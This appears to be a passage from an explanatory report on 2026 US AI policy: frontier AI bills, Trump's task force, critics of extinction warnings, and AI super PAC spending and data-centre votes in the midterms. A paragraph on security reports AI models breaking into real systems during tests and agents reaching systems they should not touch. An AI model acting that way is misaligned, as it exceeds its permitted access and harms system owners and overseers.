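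The hardest part of such a ban is defining what it covers. The 2025 statement on superintelligence was too vague to enforce. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether the system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second is whether it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second test is much easier to meet than greatly exceeding people at almost everything. A court could decide that some existing models already meet it, which could force the court to ban products that millions of people use.

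Other groups wanted something more moderate. On 16 September, a coalition that included AI safety organisations, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and said any federal law should at least have the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave stronger state laws in place.

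By early December, three bills on frontier AI looked serious, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Representative Lori Trahan, for the revised version | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
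| Public before September? | Yes, in an earlier version | No | No |
| Stage in early December | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest case of a bill that predates the September warnings. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan, a Democrat, among its supporters. It already included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. But the revised version falls short of the coalition's minimum because it lacks binding federal standards.

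The MONITOR Act would turn the Trump administration's informal control over model releases into a licensing system with published rules. The SAFE AI Act would reach further into a company's work, because its evaluators could see models before anyone planned to release them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. These two measures are the best suited to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long delay if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months.

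The biggest change was that none of the three bills in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In June, Trahan and Obernolte had circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill was also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules. Coxon's warning may have contributed to the shift, but so may the November elections and the long-standing unpopularity of preemption.

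None of the three had become law by 4 December, and after three months of public alarm Congress had stronger proposals but no new rules. Maloy was the SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer, and even the eleven bills from the summer had shown how hard it was to get a vote.

### Trump's guardrails

President Trump at first rejected the warnings. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That put him at odds with the heads of the companies he had been encouraging.

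Less than three weeks later, on 4 October, he changed course and announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

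These remarks can be reconciled. A president can accept controls that his own officials design and can drop at any time, while opposing a law that would bind him as well as the companies. The administration had already acted this way in June, when it ruled out a licensing requirement and then forced two models off the market.

The task force went further than Trump's words suggested. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This is a substantial demand, since the industry had fought audits in California. But no statute backs it, so it could be revoked, as Biden's order was.

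Nobody has shown what changed Trump's mind. Pressure from Republican voters probably didn't, because conservatives' concern about extinction hadn't grown. The approaching elections may have mattered more, since swing voters disliked the industry for other reasons. It must also have become harder to call the danger a hoax when Cruz, Musk and the people building the technology all took it seriously. If that changed his mind, insiders still had the most influence over the White House, but they now had to speak publicly to use it.

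### The case against the alarm

Some critics think the episode served the companies. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has spent years teaching people to see its products as the work of geniuses and too powerful for outsiders to understand. On this view, claiming that AI could kill everyone also implies that the company selling it has made something extraordinary. Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who build a technology must know best, and so hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger.

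Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction, and Hubinger gave a personal estimate without a calculation that anyone could check. But the idea that the fear is a sales pitch fits Coxon badly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives. The companies didn't seem to welcome the publicity either. Axios reported in its "twilight zone" article that they were "in full panic" and feared above all that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election.

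Amodei's motives are harder to separate from his interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. After two profitable quarters, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's progress could protect a leader from its rivals, so Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

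That suspicion gained some support in October, when Politico published a leaked draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Amodei may sincerely fear what AI could do and still want rules that suit his company. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly out of self-interest too, but governments were then free to make those limits stricter. Hashim worries that passing Anthropic's bill would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one.

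Lambert believes Coxon was sincere, but thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He thinks people inside the leading labs, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how everyone else sees AI. He also doubts that recursive self-improvement will work as well as they expect. He argues that AI is superhuman at mathematics and coding but still weak at intuition and creativity, and that people and organisations would still slow the process down. He takes other disasters seriously, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and worries that people will ignore them once they tire of hearing about extinction.

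Security specialists raised a more practical objection. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who said the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg made no prediction about the future and thought alignment was much harder than his own work. He argued that if the immediate problem is AI agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch, better security is a more achievable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that existing defences were built to stop human attackers, who eventually have to sleep, rather than thousands of agents working together.

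There is little sign that fear of extinction displaced this work. More than 100 organisations, including security companies and Anthropic, signed an open letter on shared cyberdefence in August. Outside evaluators and independent audits would also help catch careless testing, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

But the two diagnoses sometimes lead to different remedies. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and blamed this mostly on its operations. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Better isolation would address the mistake described in July, but it would do much less about a model that takes any opening it finds, especially once customers have given it internet access on purpose.

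## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's post, Americans voted in the midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term. Democrats won the House and the Senate. It was the first national election in which AI companies and their critics both spent heavily, and the first chance to see whether the worry about AI that Americans had reported to pollsters would affect their votes.

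### Who paid, and what they wanted

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The biggest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main funders: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

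*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method that Leading the Future copied from the cryptocurrency industry. A super PAC builds a huge fund, attacks candidates who want strict rules, and gives to allies in both parties. If it works, the super PAC rarely has to attack anyone, because politicians who have seen a colleague lose decide that regulating the industry isn't worth the risk.

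The Public First network formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, and it also has an arm for each party. It wants binding rules for frontier AI, and its main known funder is Anthropic. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit in February and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts the company's total at $40 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. That condition achieves less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money to pay its other bills and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in one reporting period.

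Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefited from it. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls them populists because they object to who controls AI more than to the technology itself. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Alliance was targeting Democrats as well as Republicans.

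The AI industry's advertising taught voters little about AI. In the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto industries' adverts "only occasionally alluded to their industries", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026).

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI-related political money in the midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million because they count different things. The largest comes from the writer Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending. Her *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) adds the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) counts money raised, much of which Leading the Future never spent on candidates.

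| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| More than $140 million | What Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two large networks on primaries alone | Sledge |

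In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts crypto's share of the $250 million at about $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, in line with the $79 million. The remaining gap between $79 million and $72.3 million probably comes from different decisions about which groups count as AI groups. Neither figure includes executives' direct donations to candidates, which White's site, Citation Needed, lists separately. Both also leave out state elections, where AI super PACs were active too, as Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

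The side that wanted stronger rules spent more on federal races. Gage counts $44.4 million from Public First, the two populist groups and their allies, against $27.9 million from the industry's side. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million still in the bank. Its spending and remaining cash total well under half of the $140 million it announced, so that figure may have included pledges or money for other work.

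Both networks spent most of their money before the autumn. Sledge's analysis of official filings, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of the money had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had $34 million available in late October and had spent $7.4 million on the general election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the network had noticed how unpopular AI had become. It may also have been saving money for 2028. Either way, its method depends on politicians fearing its money, and they had less reason to fear it when the network stayed out of close races.

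### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary in June effectively decided the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

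Bores came a close second in a field of five. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hadn't rejected the law. Fortune (2026) points out that Lasher was the favourite anyway and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but he still lost, which suggests that neither network's money was decisive.

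Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat. A person familiar with the network's strategy thought it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to an account published by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. If so, the defeat may have made it safer for other legislators to sponsor AI laws. Those legislators could also look at Utah, where the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he responded by criticising AI super PACs in his campaign, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

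Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, was giving up. Public First supported Wiener, but a Democrat was almost certain to hold the seat, and he was well known in the city for his work on housing and other subjects. His victory shows that a politician can write two AI safety bills and still win in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, though the bills may not have won him votes.

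### What the money bought in November

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's most expensive defeat. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, and estimates of their spending on her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

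The table shows some of the main races. Its vote shares for Montana and North Carolina are early counts. Alliance for a Better Future is a pro-AI group that supports Republicans.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Up to $4.8 million from the Leading the Future side for Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
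| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
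| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Michigan, Senate | About $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

Gage's claim that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered holds only if Florida's 25th district doesn't count as competitive, and Sataua lists it among the closest races. The network could also truthfully claim a high success rate. According to a tally on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries, and two had not yet faced theirs. White calls this kind of spending a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives small sums to candidates who would have won anyway.

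White also calculated that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of the money spent on those losses came from crypto super PACs, including $64 million in one Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about the AI super PACs.

The populist groups had the best record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they targeted ten people in total, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, whose defeat is harder to explain by a swing against Republicans.

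Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that swing, by the count Gage cites. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that they also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, interprets the results as a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined.

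Public First's record is the best evidence that party mattered more than AI. It supported candidates from both parties for the same reason and with money from the same network. Among the supported candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Predicting that the Democrats would win and the Republicans would lose would have been right in eight of the nine races, compared with five for predicting that every candidate backed by the AI safety group would win.

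Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning had records favourable to AI. Newsweek doesn't compare them with Republicans in similar districts who had sceptical records, so its count doesn't show whether favouring AI contributed to their defeats. If most Republicans in close seats favoured AI, most of those who lost would have favoured it too, even if the issue didn't affect the results.

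### How 56% and under 0.5% can both be right

Pollsters reached very different conclusions about how much voters cared about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects several polls from before the vote. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, compares the NBC exit poll with an earlier NBC survey. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a finding from the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

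| Poll | What it asked | Share who chose AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November | How much of a factor it was in your vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

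The first four questions let respondents choose only one issue. In the Times/Siena poll, 22% chose the economy, and AI tied for 19th. The exit poll named the subject and asked voters to rate it, and they could call any number of things a major factor. Someone who voted mainly because of prices and blamed data centres for a higher electricity bill could truthfully answer "the economy" to the Times and "major factor" to NBC.

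NBC's 56% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many voters said the same about other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its own exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Sources also differ on what NBC asked. Gage says the question was about "AI and data centers", while Reason says it was about AI data centres. If Reason is right, the 56% may include voters who object to having data centres nearby but have no other opinion about AI.

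In battleground states, the share of Times/Siena poll respondents who put AI first was still under 1%. If all of those voters had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the gap between the candidates would have changed by less than two percentage points. Among the races with vote shares in the table above, the smallest gap is 3.3 points. So voters who put AI first can't have decided those races unless they were much more common there than in the poll. AI could still have had a small effect on many people who cared more about something else.

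Campaigns acted as if AI might sway votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its public messaging for almost half of key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. One advert in Montana featured Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if there aren't many of them, and abortion and gun control have long worked that way.

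Some evidence counts against the campaigns' judgement. Reason acknowledges that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that nearly all candidates had turned against data centres, so a Democrat could no longer stand out by opposing them. Candidates may also have used the issue most in districts that were hard to win. However, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a poll for the campaign group Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, though this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

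CBS found that most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

### Forty defeats for data centres

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without crossing party lines. Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or made way for construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

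Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban into its city charter and that Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centre companies that want tax breaks. The places that voted weren't a random sample, since a measure often reaches the ballot because residents are already angry about a project. But national polls also show opposition, including a Gallup survey from May, cited by Newsweek, in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. The public was evenly split as recently as September 2025, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

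Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas hadn't differed much in these local votes. Concern about extinction, by contrast, had become more partisan.

Most of the reasons voters gave were practical. *Reason* considers higher electricity prices their main concern. They also worried about water and the local environment, and the many measures that changed zoning rules were partly about how to use the community's land. Data centres offer residents few permanent jobs in return. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he explained that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built.

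### Did these voters want to slow AI?

None of those reasons involves AI escaping human control. A Perry resident who wanted conditions on tax breaks was voting about public money, and might have voted the same way if the project had been a warehouse. A developer that paid for its own power station and recycled its water could satisfy many of these voters without making its models any safer.

Persily thought that broader anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the data centres, and that AI executives had added to this anxiety by publicly warning about job losses and other risks. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. People who feel this way may be able to vote against a local data centre, even though they can't vote against a frontier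 model. For some voters, the measures were probably an outlet for a general distrust of AI, which is very different from understanding the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone.

Votes against data centres can slow AI even if nobody intended them to, because frontier companies need huge amounts of computing power. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A town's ban can't slow AI alone, since a company can build in the next county, but states can do much more. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have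 many of these facilities.

Even a statewide ban on new data centres would be a poor way to control catastrophic risk. Existing data centres would keep running, and a company short of computing power might serve fewer customers rather than stop training its next model. It could also build abroad, where American regulators would have less power to inspect its data centres. A ban would also apply equally to a data centre that serves Netflix and one that trains a frontier model. It could still provide the extra time that Amodei wanted, but that would help only if companies and governments used the time to make AI safer.

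### What the new Congress may do

Hashim, who edits Transformer, a publication on AI policy, is the most optimistic about regulation. He expects the election to change AI policy, though he doesn't think AI decided the result. The morning after the vote, he predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. It would include tough safety standards, compulsory tests, and government approval for the most powerful models. He reasoned that Democrats might have 56 senators and would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes.

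That would get a bill to the president's desk, but Hashim concedes that Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. On Hashim's early estimate of 56 Democratic senators and 261 Democratic representatives, supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thought Trump might blame his advisers for the defeat and sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Two weeks later, Trump was still speaking against robust regulation. Hashim also expected members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less, partly because safety groups had "won big". Republicans who lost despite Public First's support might disagree, and a bill would need votes from their party.

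Congress can do some things without Trump's signature. Franzen points out that Democrats can now investigate the administration, block its nominees and bargain over spending. Greg Casar, who with Bernie Sanders had proposed the ban on superintelligence, said before the election that a Democratic House would summon the heads of AI companies to testify. Hearings can put executives' warnings on the record and force officials to explain the secret testing framework, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model.

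The new Congress may spend much of its time on AI dealing with data centres. Mamo warned against treating local votes as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment. At the same event, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted Congress to "go big", with a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before release.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) separates AI's role in the election and in voters' decisions from the effect of the results on existing policy debates. The distinction matters because a congressional majority elected because of anger about prices can still pass an AI law, and the popularity of local bans doesn't show what that law should contain.

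The industry expects some regulation and will probably fight over the details. In June, Fortune reported a prediction that a Democratic Congress would probably pass bipartisan AI rules whatever the super PACs did. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Penniman suspects that companies will ask for rules in public while making sure the rules don't do too much. Leading the Future hasn't given up, describing its work as "a multi-cycle effort" and saying that 2028 "will show who actually cares".
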